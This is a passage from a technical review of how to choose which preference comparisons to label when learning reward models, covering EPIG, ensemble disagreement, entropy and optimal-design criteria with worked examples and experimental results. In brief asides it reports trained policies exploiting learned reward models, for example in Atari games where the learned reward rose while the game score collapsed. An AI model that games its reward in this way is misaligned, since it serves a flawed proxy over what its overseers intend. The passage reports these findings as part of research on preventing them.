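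Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, examine a joint variant, JEPIG, which considers a whole set of target answers at once. It equals the ordinary information gain minus the gain the query would still offer if the learner already knew all those answers. For the question about A, this is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. JEPIG can require less computation when choosing queries in batches. Computing it exactly would require retraining for many possible sets of target answers, so they approximate it by training a second model on the first model's predictions for the targets.

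JEPIG never exceeds ordinary information gain, and the two are equal if the target set contains the query itself. A large and varied target set can therefore bring back the original problem.

### Experiments with EPIG

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested EPIG on classification, where a label gives the category of one item instead of the better of two. In the first experiment, the learner had to separate two classes of points on a plane, choosing 50 points to label from a pool of 100,000. Over 100 runs, ordinary information gain did far worse than random choice because it kept selecting extreme points, while EPIG performed well. Ordinary information gain did even worse with larger pools because they contain more outliers.

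On three standard datasets, of telescope readings, satellite images and speech, EPIG matched or beat ordinary information gain with both a random forest and a neural network. Each dataset was tested with 300 labels and 20 runs. On images of handwritten digits, EPIG beat both ordinary information gain and random choice in three settings. The gap was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, so 80% of it was irrelevant.

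They also drew the targets from the pool itself, since a real user might not know the target distribution. EPIG still performed well, even in the task with 1s and 7s. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that the exact target matters little if most of the difficulty lies in learning general features, such as the shapes of strokes, because labels on many kinds of image then help. In that case, they expect EPIG to do no better than ordinary information gain.

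### Guessing the target

To state the target distribution in preference training, we have to guess how the later policy will behave and which of its behaviours to compare. We can guess the behaviour correctly and still choose the wrong comparisons. If the target comparisons in the example set each policy's trajectory against an empty segment, they involve the same two trajectories as before, but A no longer cancels. The EPIG scores become 0.38 for "A against nothing" and 0.03 for "B against C". If we mix these targets with comparisons between the two policies, EPIG selects the useless question, "A against nothing", once comparisons with an empty segment make up more than about 45% of the mixture.

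Drawing targets from the pool also fails here. If the targets are the two available queries in equal numbers, the scores are 0.26 for A and 0.15 for "B against C". This shortcut's success on digits is therefore weak evidence that it will work for preference training, where the pool comes from earlier policies and may contain little of the later policy's behaviour.

A target distribution can also leave out a policy that matters. Suppose a third policy passes through event D, whose reward is independent of those of A, B and C, and the learner excludes this policy from the targets because it looks poor. A query about D then scores zero, and no answer about A, B or C can raise that score. If D is excellent, the learner will never find out. A learner using ordinary information gain would eventually query D, so it has some protection against wrongly excluding a policy.

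### The cost of a belief over neural rewards

Computing any of these scores requires sampling many reward models from the belief. That is manageable for a short list of weights, but a normal belief over a neural network's parameters needs a covariance for every pair of them. For a small network with 5,000 parameters, the covariance matrix has 25 million entries.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the belief to a few directions in which the network's parameters can vary. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a reward model on eight labelled queries and records its parameters as they change. The main directions of change form a matrix A, and the method represents every plausible network as

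θ = A·z + θ₀,

where θ₀ is the result of the initial training and z has 200 entries. The covariance matrix for z has only 40,000. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief about z, using a linear approximation to the Bradley-Terry curve. The filter needs only the latest answer, whereas the competing methods train again on all the answers so far. Drawing 100 values of z then gives 100 reward models with which to estimate information gain.

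They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks. In each task, a program answered 60 queries from a pool of 150,000. The method took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, and 780 for random sampling of the last layer's weights. It was about five times as fast as training five separate networks. It predicted unseen answers at least as well as every other method, and its probabilities had the lowest calibration error.

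Choosing queries by information gain contributed little to this success. On the paper's measure of learning speed, it improved on random queries by only 0.01 for PreferenceEKF (p = 0.077), compared with 0.12 for the five separate networks. Even with random queries, PreferenceEKF scored about 0.04 higher than the five networks did with chosen queries. In a further test with labels from many people, information gain did not beat random choice for any method, perhaps because the people's preferences differed.

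The advantage in predicting answers also did not lead to better policies. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on fixed datasets using the learned rewards, and all the active methods led to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of policies trained on the true reward. This is a mild test, since training on a fixed dataset limits how far a policy can move into behaviour outside the reward model's training data. But the result is consistent with the example, because the queries were chosen for information about the whole reward function, and the score did not favour the parts on which the choice of policy depended. Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

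## Choosing queries by disagreement among reward models

A few separately trained reward models can approximate a full belief over reward functions. Models trained on the same labels from different random initial weights should predict similar rewards for behaviour that the labels cover and different rewards for other behaviour. The learner can then request labels for the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Researchers have used this rule since 2017, and it is still a common default, although its advantage over random choice has varied between experiments.

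### The algorithm

Each round of labelling has five steps:

1. Train several reward models on all the labels so far, each from different random starting weights.
2. Draw many candidate pairs of segments at random from the stored behaviour.
3. Use each model to predict the probability that a person prefers the first segment in each pair.
4. Calculate the variance of these predictions for each pair.
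5. Send the pairs with the highest variance to a person, and add the answers to the labels.

Christiano and colleagues used three models and drew ten candidate pairs for each pair they sent out for labeling. Each model trained on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so a label could appear several times in one sample and not at all in another. The policy trained on the average of the three models' rewards. Averaging can improve a policy even if the queries are random, so a fair test of choosing queries by disagreement compares it with another way of choosing them and averages the rewards in both cases.

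### Ignorance and close calls

A simpler rule selects the pairs for which the average prediction is closest to 50%, where entropy is highest. It works with a single model but, like volume removal, it doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to a lack of data from uncertainty due to two options being about equally good. Suppose two reward models make predictions for two queries about a walking robot. One query compares two similar walks, and the other compares a walk with an unfamiliar crawl.

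| Query | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Entropy of the average (nats) | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk against similar walk | 52% | 48% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.0004 |
| Walk against crawl | 95% | 55% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.04 |

Entropy selects the pair of walks, while disagreement selects the walk and the crawl. Both models predict close to 50% for the two walks, and if they are right, even a thousand answers will leave the prediction near there. Their predictions for the walk and the crawl conflict, so at least one is wrong, and a few answers would show which is closer to the truth.

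The two scores are related. Write p for one model's prediction and p̄ for the average over models. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p between models + average of p(1 − p).

The left side is the variance of the answer under the average prediction, and it ranks queries in the same order as entropy. The first term on the right, the variance between models, is the disagreement, which more labels can remove. The other term, the average of p(1 − p), is the noise in the person's answers. For the crawl, the equation is 0.1875 = 0.04 + 0.1475. Dividing the disagreement by 2p̄(1 − p̄) approximates the information gain, giving 0.11 nats here compared with an exact value of 0.12.

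In the example with events A, B and C, answers are numbers, so each model predicts a reward difference. In a large ensemble drawn from the learner's belief, these predictions would have a variance of 4 for "A against nothing" and 1 + 1 = 2 for "B against C". Choosing by disagreement therefore selects the question about A, even though its answer cannot change the choice of policy. Converting the differences into Bradley-Terry probabilities reduces the variances to 0.10 and 0.07 but preserves their order. Information gain also selects the question about A, because with a noise variance of 1 it equals ½ ln(1 + v) for a query with variance v, which increases with v.

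### Comparisons with random choice

Christiano and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing or replacing them one at a time. A program that knew the true reward answered the queries, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. In some tasks, choosing queries at random worked better than choosing them by disagreement.

Changing when the labels arrived had a clearer effect. Normally, about a quarter of the robot labels and 500 labels per game described an untrained policy's behaviour, and the rest arrived at a falling rate as the policy trained. When all the labels came at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, for example, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so a rally could go on indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues attribute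 this to the change in the states the policy visits. For the games, they fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 labels so that new behaviour would have enough weight.

The remaining tests changed the form of the labels or how the reward model was fitted. On the robots, comparing single time steps instead of clips gave much worse results for the same number of labels. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. On the robots, learning from comparisons also worked much better than fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward, but neither was consistently better on the games. Another test used a single reward model with random queries, and another used dropout as the only regularization. Christiano and colleagues had adopted the ensemble and the extra regularization because both seemed to help in early experiments, but they do not discuss the results of removing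 either.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, stopped choosing queries by disagreement. They found that it did not improve on random choice and that it slowed reward model updates, though they give no figures. They drew their random queries from the trajectories of the latest training iteration, so the queries already showed recent behaviour.

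Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs with 6,800 labels each and used them to train new policies from scratch without further labels. This did not work significantly better than labelling during training in any of the nine games. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the policy found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly, and the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, people or programs could mark such behaviour down once the policy began to show it often.

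The most favourable result for disagreement comes from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated judges. *B-Pref* compared random choice, disagreement, entropy, coverage sampling and a hybrid rule on a four-legged robot learning to walk, with ten runs each. Coverage sampling spreads the queries out so that no candidate is far from a chosen one. The hybrid first shortlists uncertain pairs and then spreads the queries among them. Disagreement and entropy gave the highest returns. Coverage sampling did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

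All these runs were on one robot, so they do not overturn the mixed results on other tasks. They are also weak evidence on whether disagreement is better than entropy. Some of the simulated judges always give the same answer to the same query, so their answers contain no noise that could be confused with ignorance when queries are scored by entropy. People are less consistent, so the difference between the two scores should matter more with them.

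Lee and colleagues also varied the number of queries at each stage while keeping the total the same. Starting with twice or half as many as usual made little difference in most environments. Using early labels alone therefore seems to fail because later behaviour has no labels, and the exact schedule matters less.

### Recent results

An ensemble is useful for choosing queries only if its models stay different, but Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found in *PB²* that the models quickly become alike. In a task where a point moves across a square arena, the models gave very similar rewards to each location, and the policies trained on them followed overlapping paths. On simulated walking and running tasks, Driss and colleagues gave each policy in a small group its own reward model from an ensemble. The results were close to those of the method by Hu and colleagues, which uses one policy and does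 not try to represent uncertainty about the reward.

This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured the policies' returns and did not use disagreement to choose queries. The results in the arena were also less clear. With four queries, the group with separate reward models had an average return of −321, compared with −406 for Hu and colleagues' method, but the standard deviations over five runs were 95 and 165. With ten queries, the two returns were almost equal.

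*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to balance the preferences of several simulated judges. On a simulated cheetah, it compared random queries with the highest-entropy queries from a pool ten times as large. Over five runs, the highest-entropy queries stayed slightly ahead. Segment length mattered more; with 300 queries per judge, 50-step segments eventually led to higher returns than 35-step or single-step ones. However, people take longer to judge longer clips, so this comparison does not hold labelling time fixed.

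Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, added predicted preference to uncertainty. With p again standing for each model's probability that the first segment is better, their score is

score = average of p + standard deviation of p.

They describe this as favouring segments with high and uncertain rewards. But with two models, the sum equals the higher of the two predictions. The query about the walk and the crawl would score 0.95, and so would a query for which both models predicted 95%. The answer to that second query would probably teach the learner little. The rule therefore also selects pairs in which the first segment looks clearly better than the second.

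Even so, the rule worked well on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm. The success rate, averaged over training, was 76.1% with the rule and 69.3% without it, and it was higher on every task. One task, Sweep Into, accounted for over a third of the difference. Its success rate was 36.4% with the rule and 11.2% without, with standard errors of about 12 and 10 points. On harder tasks, the rule also did better than choosing queries by disagreement or by entropy. Nabail and colleagues did not test a rule that used predicted preference alone, so the benefit may come from including a good segment in each query rather than from the uncertainty term. They also used the reward models' uncertainty to decide which behaviour to try, but the average fell only to 75.5% when they left that out.

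### Why the gains are often small

One possible reason is that small ensembles estimate uncertainty badly. Suppose we draw three reward models at random from the learner's belief in the example with A, B and C. One time in three, their predictions will vary more for "B against C" than for "A against nothing", even though the true variance for "B against C" is half as large. In this example the error happens to lead to the useful question, but in general it makes the choice of queries more random. Real ensembles may do worse if, as Driss and colleagues found, the models are near copies of each other rather than independent draws.

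One could test this explanation by improving the uncertainty estimates while keeping everything else the same, including the candidate pool. Zhou and Biyik's experiments come close to this test. If poor estimates were the main obstacle, their better-calibrated method should have gained more from choosing its queries than five separately trained networks did, but it gained much less. However, their method was already more accurate with random queries, which may have left less room for improvement.

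Uncertain pairs may also be strange or hard to judge. Reward models are likely to disagree about behaviour unlike anything in their training data, such as a robot lying on its back and twitching, and a person may have no useful opinion about two such clips. But the difficulty of judging such clips cannot explain why choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random in some of Christiano and colleagues' tests, because a program with access to the true reward gave all the answers.

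Ties are not a convincing explanation either. Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 queries with a judge that declared a tie whenever two segments had nearly equal rewards. Disagreement and entropy produced more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns. A tie is informative, since the reward model can learn from it that two segments deserve similar scores.

Wrong answers to close questions do more damage than ties. Driss and colleagues had a program answer at random whenever the two returns differed by less than 10%. On one walking task, Hu and colleagues' method reached a return of about 400 under these conditions, compared with about 750 for a method that rewards several policies for behaving in recognizably different ways. With perfect answers, the two methods performed about equally well. This shows that hard questions can lower the return, but it doesn't show that choosing by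 disagreement produces more of them than choosing at random. A direct test would compare disagreement with random choice while varying only how often the judge errs on close pairs. Ideally, people would also answer the questions, since the comparisons by Christiano, Lee and Adikari and their colleagues all used simulated answers.

A third possibility is redundancy, since the highest-scoring pairs in a batch may all show the same thing. If the learner in the example had to choose two queries together and could repeat one, disagreement would select "A against nothing" twice, because its variance of 4 does not fall until an answer arrives. Those two answers would provide 1.10 nats of information, compared with 1.35 for one answer to each query. The hybrid rule in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues was designed to avoid such repetition, yet it did worse than disagreement or entropy alone, which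 counts against redundancy as the main problem, at least on that robot. Asking the same number of questions one at a time would be a cleaner test, because it removes the batch without adding a rule for spreading the queries out.

Finally, disagreement may select queries about behaviour that the policy no longer produces. Reward models can disagree strongly about an early stumble that a trained robot will never repeat, and Hu and colleagues found that disagreement tends to select pairs outside the current policy's behaviour. This explanation is plausible because collecting labels only at the start, or stopping collection altogether, is harmful. Adikari and colleagues' experiment cannot test it, because all their queries came from behaviour recorded before reward learning began. Ibarz and colleagues' null result is evidence against it if they drew the candidates for disagreement from the latest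 trajectories, as they did for random choice.

Comparing disagreement with random choice, both on all stored behaviour and on recent behaviour only, would settle whether old behaviour is the obstacle. If it is, disagreement should outperform random choice by more when selecting from recent behaviour only. Disagreement might still waste labels in that case. In the example, both policies pass through A, so A is always part of recent behaviour, and disagreement would select it whether or not older behaviour is included.

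## Optimal design with the later policy as the target

An ensemble of reward models gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, a formula gives the uncertainty directly and shows, before anyone answers a query, how much the answer would reduce it. Optimal design is the branch of statistics that uses such formulas to choose measurements. The designer must specify which quantity the answers should help estimate precisely, so the calculation can explicitly include the later policy.

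### The information matrix for comparisons

As in the regret bound, write θ for the reward weights and x for the difference between the total features of a query's two segments. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers the first segment with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀx)). Summing over the labelled queries gives the information matrix

M = Σ p(1 − p) · xxᵀ.

With many labels, the fitted weights are approximately normally distributed around the true ones with covariance M⁻¹. The variance of any weighted sum cᵀθ is then cᵀM⁻¹c.

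The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer when the two choices are coded as 1 and 0. It is 0.25 when people are evenly split, 0.09 when 90% of them agree and 0.0099 when 99% agree. For the same feature difference, an evenly split comparison therefore provides about 25 times as much information as a 99:1 comparison. The design matrix V in the regret bound omits this factor, and the constant κ makes up for the omission.

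Adding a query multiplies the determinant of M by 1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀM⁻¹x. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) uses this identity to score candidates without calculating a new determinant for each one. A query scores well if the reward difference is uncertain and the answer is hard to predict even for someone who knows the weights.

### Five criteria

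M has many entries, so comparing two sets of queries requires reducing it to a single number. The standard ways of doing so have letters for names:

- *D-optimality* maximizes the determinant of M, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights.
- *A-optimality* minimizes the average variance of the individual weights.
- *G-optimality* minimizes the largest prediction variance, xᵀM⁻¹x, over a set of possible queries.
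- *V-optimality*, also called I-optimality, minimizes the average prediction variance over chosen test points.
- *c-optimality* minimizes the variance of one chosen quantity, cᵀM⁻¹c.

In *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*, Mussmann (2026) writes the V-optimality criterion as the trace of M⁻¹L, where L is the average of zzᵀ over the test points z. To target the later policy, a designer can build L from the behaviour that policy will produce. Setting L = ccᵀ gives c-optimality.

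In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that D- and G-optimality lead to the same design if every answer is equally noisy and the designer can divide the labels among queries in any proportions. Let π(x) be the share of labels that go to query x, and let V(π) = Σ π(x) · xxᵀ. The average of xᵀV(π)⁻¹x, weighted by π, always equals d, the number of features, so the largest value is at least d. If some query had a value above d, moving a small share of the labels to it would raise the determinant of V(π). The design with the highest determinant therefore has a largest value of exactly d, the lowest possible.

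*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to questions that ask a person to rank several answers. It also shows that, with d features, there is an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 questions, however large the pool. For 36 features, the limit is 666 questions.

### What the criteria select in the example

In the example with events A, B and C, answers are numbers with noise variance 1, so every query has weight 1 instead of p(1 − p). The prior adds 1/4, 1 and 1 to the diagonal of M. The table gives each criterion before any answer and after one answer to each query. The first row shows the determinant of M⁻¹, so lower is better in every row.

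| Criterion | Quantity | Before | After "A against nothing" | After "B against C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Determinant of the covariance | 4 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| A | Average variance of the three rewards | 2 | 0.93 | 1.78 |
| G | Larger variance of the two queries' reward differences | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| V | Average variance of the two policies' returns | 5 | 1.8 | 4.67 |
| c | Variance of the difference between the returns | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |

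Only c-optimality selects the useful query. D-optimality makes the same choices as information gain. It selects the query about A first, because that divides the determinant by 5, while "B against C" would divide it by 3. It then selects "B against C", which still divides the determinant by 3, while a second query about A would divide it by 1.8. Over many labels, each query gets half, so half of the labels can't affect the choice of policy.

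V-optimality fails even though its test points are the behaviour of the two policies that might turn out best. Summing the variances of the states each policy visits, instead of taking the variance of its return, gives the same 5, 1.8 and 4.67. V-optimality also takes longer than D-optimality to reach the useful question. After one answer about A, a second would cut the average variance from 1.8 to 1.44, while "B against C" would cut it to 1.47, so V-optimality selects A again.

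The reason is that the average variance of two returns has two parts:

½[Var G₁ + Var G₂] = Var[(G₁ + G₂)/2] + ¼ Var[G₁ − G₂].

Before any answer, this equals 5, and 4.5 of it is uncertainty about how good the two policies are on average. That uncertainty is irrelevant to choosing between them. An answer about A reduces the 4.5 to 1.3 and leaves the remaining 0.5 unchanged. V-optimality would have chosen "B against C" first only if the variance of r_A had been below about 0.77 instead of 4.

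Even with a perfect forecast of where the later policies will go, the designer therefore has to subtract one policy's visits from the other's and target the difference.

### Designing for differences

With more than two policies there are many differences to estimate. Transductive design chooses measurements to improve predictions at specified points, which need not be among the points that can receive labels. Fiez, Jain and colleagues applied the idea in 2019 to linear bandits, in which a learner looks for the best of several options whose rewards are weighted sums of features. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe the objective as choosing the label shares λ that minimize

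max over z₁, z₂ of ‖z₁ − z₂‖_V(λ)⁻¹ / |(z₁ − z₂)ᵀθ*|,

where z₁ and z₂ are the features of two options. The numerator is proportional to the standard error of their estimated reward difference, and the denominator is the true difference. For the same numerator, telling apart two options that differ by 0.1 takes 100 times as many labels as telling apart two that differ by 1.

If the options are policies, z is the total features a policy collects on average, and anything the policies share cancels. The example has only one pair of policies, so the method reduces to c-optimality. But real problems have far too many policies to list. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that finding the two policies with the largest ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_V⁻¹ is computationally intractable even when the states and actions fit in a table.

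Choosing one query at a time can also go wrong, because some queries are useful only in combination. Suppose the learner cannot compare B with C directly, but can compare B with E and E with C, where E is an event whose reward has a variance of 100. Either answer alone cuts the variance of r_B − r_C only from 2 to 1.99, because the reward of E is so uncertain. The two answers together cut it to 1. A greedy rule would rank each of these queries below any query that cuts the variance by 0.02.

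Mussmann bounds how much worse greedy selection can be than the best set of the same size for A- and V-optimality. Let h be the largest ratio of a query's initial prediction variance to the noise variance. Greedy selection leaves at most h + 1.58 times as much variance as the best set. Mussmann also constructs problems where it leaves (1 + h)/5 times as much, which is about 20 times for h = 100. In these problems, greedy selection picks queries about one weight at a time, but a set of queries that each mix several weights would leave much less variance. The problem is milder for D-optimality. Greedy selection then achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant, by a classical result that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use.

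### Protecting the worst prompt

Most designs for preference data target accurate predictions for every query in a pool, however rarely the later policy will face it, rather than differences between policies.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, repeatedly pick the prompt and pair of responses with the largest ‖φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′)‖_M⁻¹, using the current weights to calculate p(1 − p). The final policy answers each prompt with the response that has the highest estimated reward. After T labels, the gap between its true reward and the best response's is at most of order d√(κ/T) on the prompt where it does worst, ignoring logarithms.

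They also prove that choosing prompts at random can leave this worst-case loss constant. In their construction, all but one of N prompts have a feature difference of (1, 0), and the exceptional prompt has (−½, √3/2). The better response wins by the same margin on every prompt, but a learner that has seen only ordinary prompts attributes the whole margin to the first feature and picks the wrong response to the exceptional one. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens with a probability of at least 98% and loses 9.2 units of reward on that prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the loss is only 0.0009. The guarantee is therefore valuable if a single bad response could be disastrous, but it implies little about average performance.

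They compared the method only with random choice. On film reviews, with GPT-2 as the language model and a sentiment classifier as judge, a reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 available comparisons, chosen by the method, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. When the method chose 10%, the policy trained with the resulting reward model beat the policy from the random 40% in 60% of cases. On dialogues with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma, the win rate was also 60%, but they had filled over half of the training pool with close pairs to make selection matter more.

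In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) choose all the pairs before collecting any answers, which suits the way companies hire annotators. Their method, ODPO, calculates a nearly D-optimal division of the labels among the pairs in the pool. Its worst-prompt regret is of order d/√T, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They also explain that comparing the two best responses to a prompt may waste a label, because if the responses have nearly the same features, x is close to zero and the answer gives almost no information about θ.

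The constants in the ODPO bound are large. With 100 features, the bound on expected regret drops below 2, the largest regret possible under the paper's assumptions, only after about 33 million labels. The bound describes how regret shrinks with more labels, but a developer can't use it to decide how many to buy. The guarantee also requires the whole pool in advance. If prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them, no method can guarantee that regret shrinks to zero.

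Mukherjee and colleagues also fix the label shares in advance. They bound the largest prediction error over all the questions, and show that the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs falls exponentially with the number of labels. In a test with 2,000 questions and five answers to each, their method needed 150 rankings to match the method of Das and colleagues with 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dialogue data, with two answers each, it needed 300 labels to match both random choice and the method of Das and colleagues with 1,000. All the rankings and labels came from a simulation that used exactly the form of model the learner was fitting, so these results show how the design performs when its assumptions hold.

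Kveton and colleagues adapted D-optimality to direct preference optimization in 2025. According to Zhao and Jun, the method's guarantee limits the worst error in the predicted log-odds of an answer, so it too covers the whole pool.

### Choosing annotators as well as comparisons

Liu and colleagues choose the annotator along with the comparison. They give each annotator a consistency β for each topic, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−βθᵀx)) and one answer contributes β²p(1 − p) · xxᵀ to M. A more consistent annotator can be less informative. For a reward difference of 2, an annotator with β = 1 contributes 0.105 · xxᵀ, while one with β = 2 contributes 0.071 · xxᵀ because the second annotator's answer is almost certain.

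They prove that their adaptive choices approach the D-optimal design as labels accumulate. They then choose a policy by its pessimistic return, the lowest return under any plausible weights. The regret bound for this policy depends on the standard error of the best policy's return, so the guarantee takes the later policy into account, but they still choose queries to reduce the determinant. Even if they chose queries to reduce the variance of the best policy's return, they would start with A in the example, because an answer to A reduces the variance of either policy's return from 5 to 1.8, while an answer to the other query reduces it only to 4.67.

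Their experiments include versions that choose only the comparisons or only the annotators, to show where the benefit comes from. In a simulation with five features and 1,000 labels chosen one at a time, choosing the comparisons by D-optimality cut the average error in the weights from 3.30 to 1.48. Choosing the annotators as well cut it to 1.25.

The results differed on real preferences. Liu and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of conversations scored by people from many backgrounds. They fitted 3,072 weights to 5,000 labels, then used each reward model to pick one of the two to four responses to each question. The table shows the average human score of the picked responses, for labels collected in batches of 50 and 100.

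| How the method chose labels | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators by D-optimality | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotators only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Comparisons only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Comparisons by the method of Das and colleagues | 66.19 | 66.12 |
| Everything at random | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Choosing comparisons by D-optimality, with annotators assigned at random, did slightly worse than choosing both at random. It also scored below random choice on all nine outside tests of reward accuracy in batches of 100, and on five of them in batches of 50. Choosing comparisons did help when the annotators were also chosen well. But these results give little reason to expect a benefit from D-optimal comparisons alone, and they conflict with the large gains that Das and colleagues report for their own method.

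Redundancy within batches may be part of the reason, because the method takes the 50 or 100 highest-scoring candidates without updating M between picks. But in the simulation, the comparisons-only version still far outperformed random choice when both used batches of 100, so batching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Building the pool from plausible policies

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues account for the later policy when generating the candidate pairs. Their learner samples reward weights from its current beliefs, trains a policy on them and runs it. It pairs the resulting trajectory with one from the policy that is best under the current estimate. It collects pairs without asking for judgments until judging them all would increase the determinant of the design matrix by a set factor, then uses greedy D-optimality to choose which pairs a person should judge. It can stop choosing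 once the selected pairs raise the determinant as much as judging every pair once would have.

This pool suits the later policy much better than a pool of arbitrary segments. In the example, each trajectory passes through A and then B or C, so a pair either has identical trajectories or compares "B against C". "A against nothing" is never a candidate, so D-optimality selects the right query without a special criterion. In larger problems, trajectories also differ in ways that do not affect the choice of policy, and D-optimality will still use labels on those differences.

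The analysis guarantees that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. This total includes the regret of the policies used during learning as well as the later ones. In the main experiment, a simulated cart balanced a pole and a program answered the preference queries. All versions performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and the version with optimal design needed considerably fewer queries. The task is simple, and an earlier version that had every pair judged also solved it, so the experiment shows a reduction in labels more than an improvement in the final policy.

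### Close calls

D- and G-optimality measure how uncertain a reward difference is but ignore its estimated value. Zhao and Jun argue that this wastes labels. If the plausible differences run from 1 to 5 for one pair of responses and from −0.5 to 0.5 for another, G-optimality favours the first pair because its range is wider. But that range is entirely positive, so the better response is already clear, and only the second pair's order is in doubt.

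They propose minimizing the largest value of ‖x‖_M⁻¹ / |xᵀθ*| over the pool, using estimates of θ* that improve from round to round. A simpler version asks about the pair with the largest

(half-width of the interval) − |estimated reward difference|.

Suppose there are d independent queries, with a reward difference of ε for one and 1 for the rest. Asking about the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² labels to get every order right, while the new rule takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 queries and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also proves a lower bound that matches the leading term for its main method, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on how lopsided the answers can be.

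They tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dialogue data in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Its choices led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than those of all five alternatives. D-optimality did well early but improved little afterward, while choosing the pairs closest to a tie started slowly and nearly caught up. The simpler rule combines these two criteria, which may explain why it did well throughout.

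The goal here is to order every pair in the pool correctly, which is different from achieving low regret. Misordering two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the regret, yet the rule uses most of its labels on such close pairs. Scheid and colleagues chose regret as their objective because two responses can be so close that it hardly matters which is better. The transductive objective shares the rule's weakness when a designer applies it to policies with nearly equal returns. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final language model, and suggest looking for a design that targets the final model directly.

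### Fixed features

Like the regret bound, all these guarantees assume fixed features. Zhao and Jun keep them fixed by freezing the language model and training only a linear layer on top. Mukherjee and colleagues compress 768-number embeddings to six or ten numbers before combining them into features, which keeps d at 36 or 100. If developers train the whole reward model, a label can change the features of every later candidate.

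Even frozen features are a problem when there are thousands of them. ODPO's guarantee assumes at least d² labels for d features, or 9.4 million for the 3,072 features in the PRISM experiment. With fewer labels than features, M has no inverse, and a small added constant determines the uncertainty in every untested direction. D-optimality then spreads labels over thousands of directions, few of which may distinguish the policies that matter. This may help explain why it did so well with five features and so poorly on PRISM.

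For neural reward models, Liu and colleagues suggest replacing x with the gradient of the predicted reward difference with respect to the network's parameters. This treats the network as linear near its current parameters, and they have no guarantee for it. Their method again had the lowest error when they tested it on a nonlinear reward, but that reward had only five parameters, far fewer than a network with billions. Foggo and Yu (2019) provide some support for using transductive design outside linear models. In *Analyzing Data Selection Techniques with Tools from the Theory of Information Losses*, they prove that the quantities it minimizes also limit how much information a learned representation loses about the labels.

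### A correct model

Optimal design can be worse than random choice if the reward model has the wrong form. Suppose again that the reward model can only multiply the length of a response by a fixed number, but people prefer 200 words to both 100 and 300. D-optimality selects the largest difference in length, so it always compares 100 words with 300. People value those equally, so the fitted slope stays near zero and p stays near ½, which keeps this query's score the highest. More answers strengthen the false conclusion that length does not matter, and no query includes a 200-word response. Random choice would at least collect some answers that contradict the model.

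The mistake doesn't show up in M⁻¹, because the formula assumes the model is correct. A designer can guard against this by reserving some labels for random queries and checking whether the model predicts them. The simulations by Mukherjee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues cannot test this risk, because in both, the learner's model had the correct form. On PRISM, a wrong model could explain the poor results for D-optimal comparisons, but so could the number of features.

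### Knowing p(1 − p) in advance

The best queries depend on p, and p depends on the weights the learner is trying to estimate. Liu and colleagues start with an initial set of labels and update p after each answer or batch. Mukherjee and colleagues replace p(1 − p) with a constant lower bound, so they can plan every query in advance. Das and colleagues use p(1 − p) in their theory but drop it in their experiments to save computation.

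A method that omits the factor p(1 − p) can favour comparisons with obvious answers. Suppose one candidate has xᵀM⁻¹x = 10 and p = 0.99, and another has xᵀM⁻¹x = 1 and p = 0.6. With the factor, their scores are 0.10 and 0.24, so the second is better, but a method without it would choose the first. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that designs that omit the factor need not be optimal. In their simulation, a method that included it left an error of 1.48 in the weights, compared with 1.84 for one that did not.

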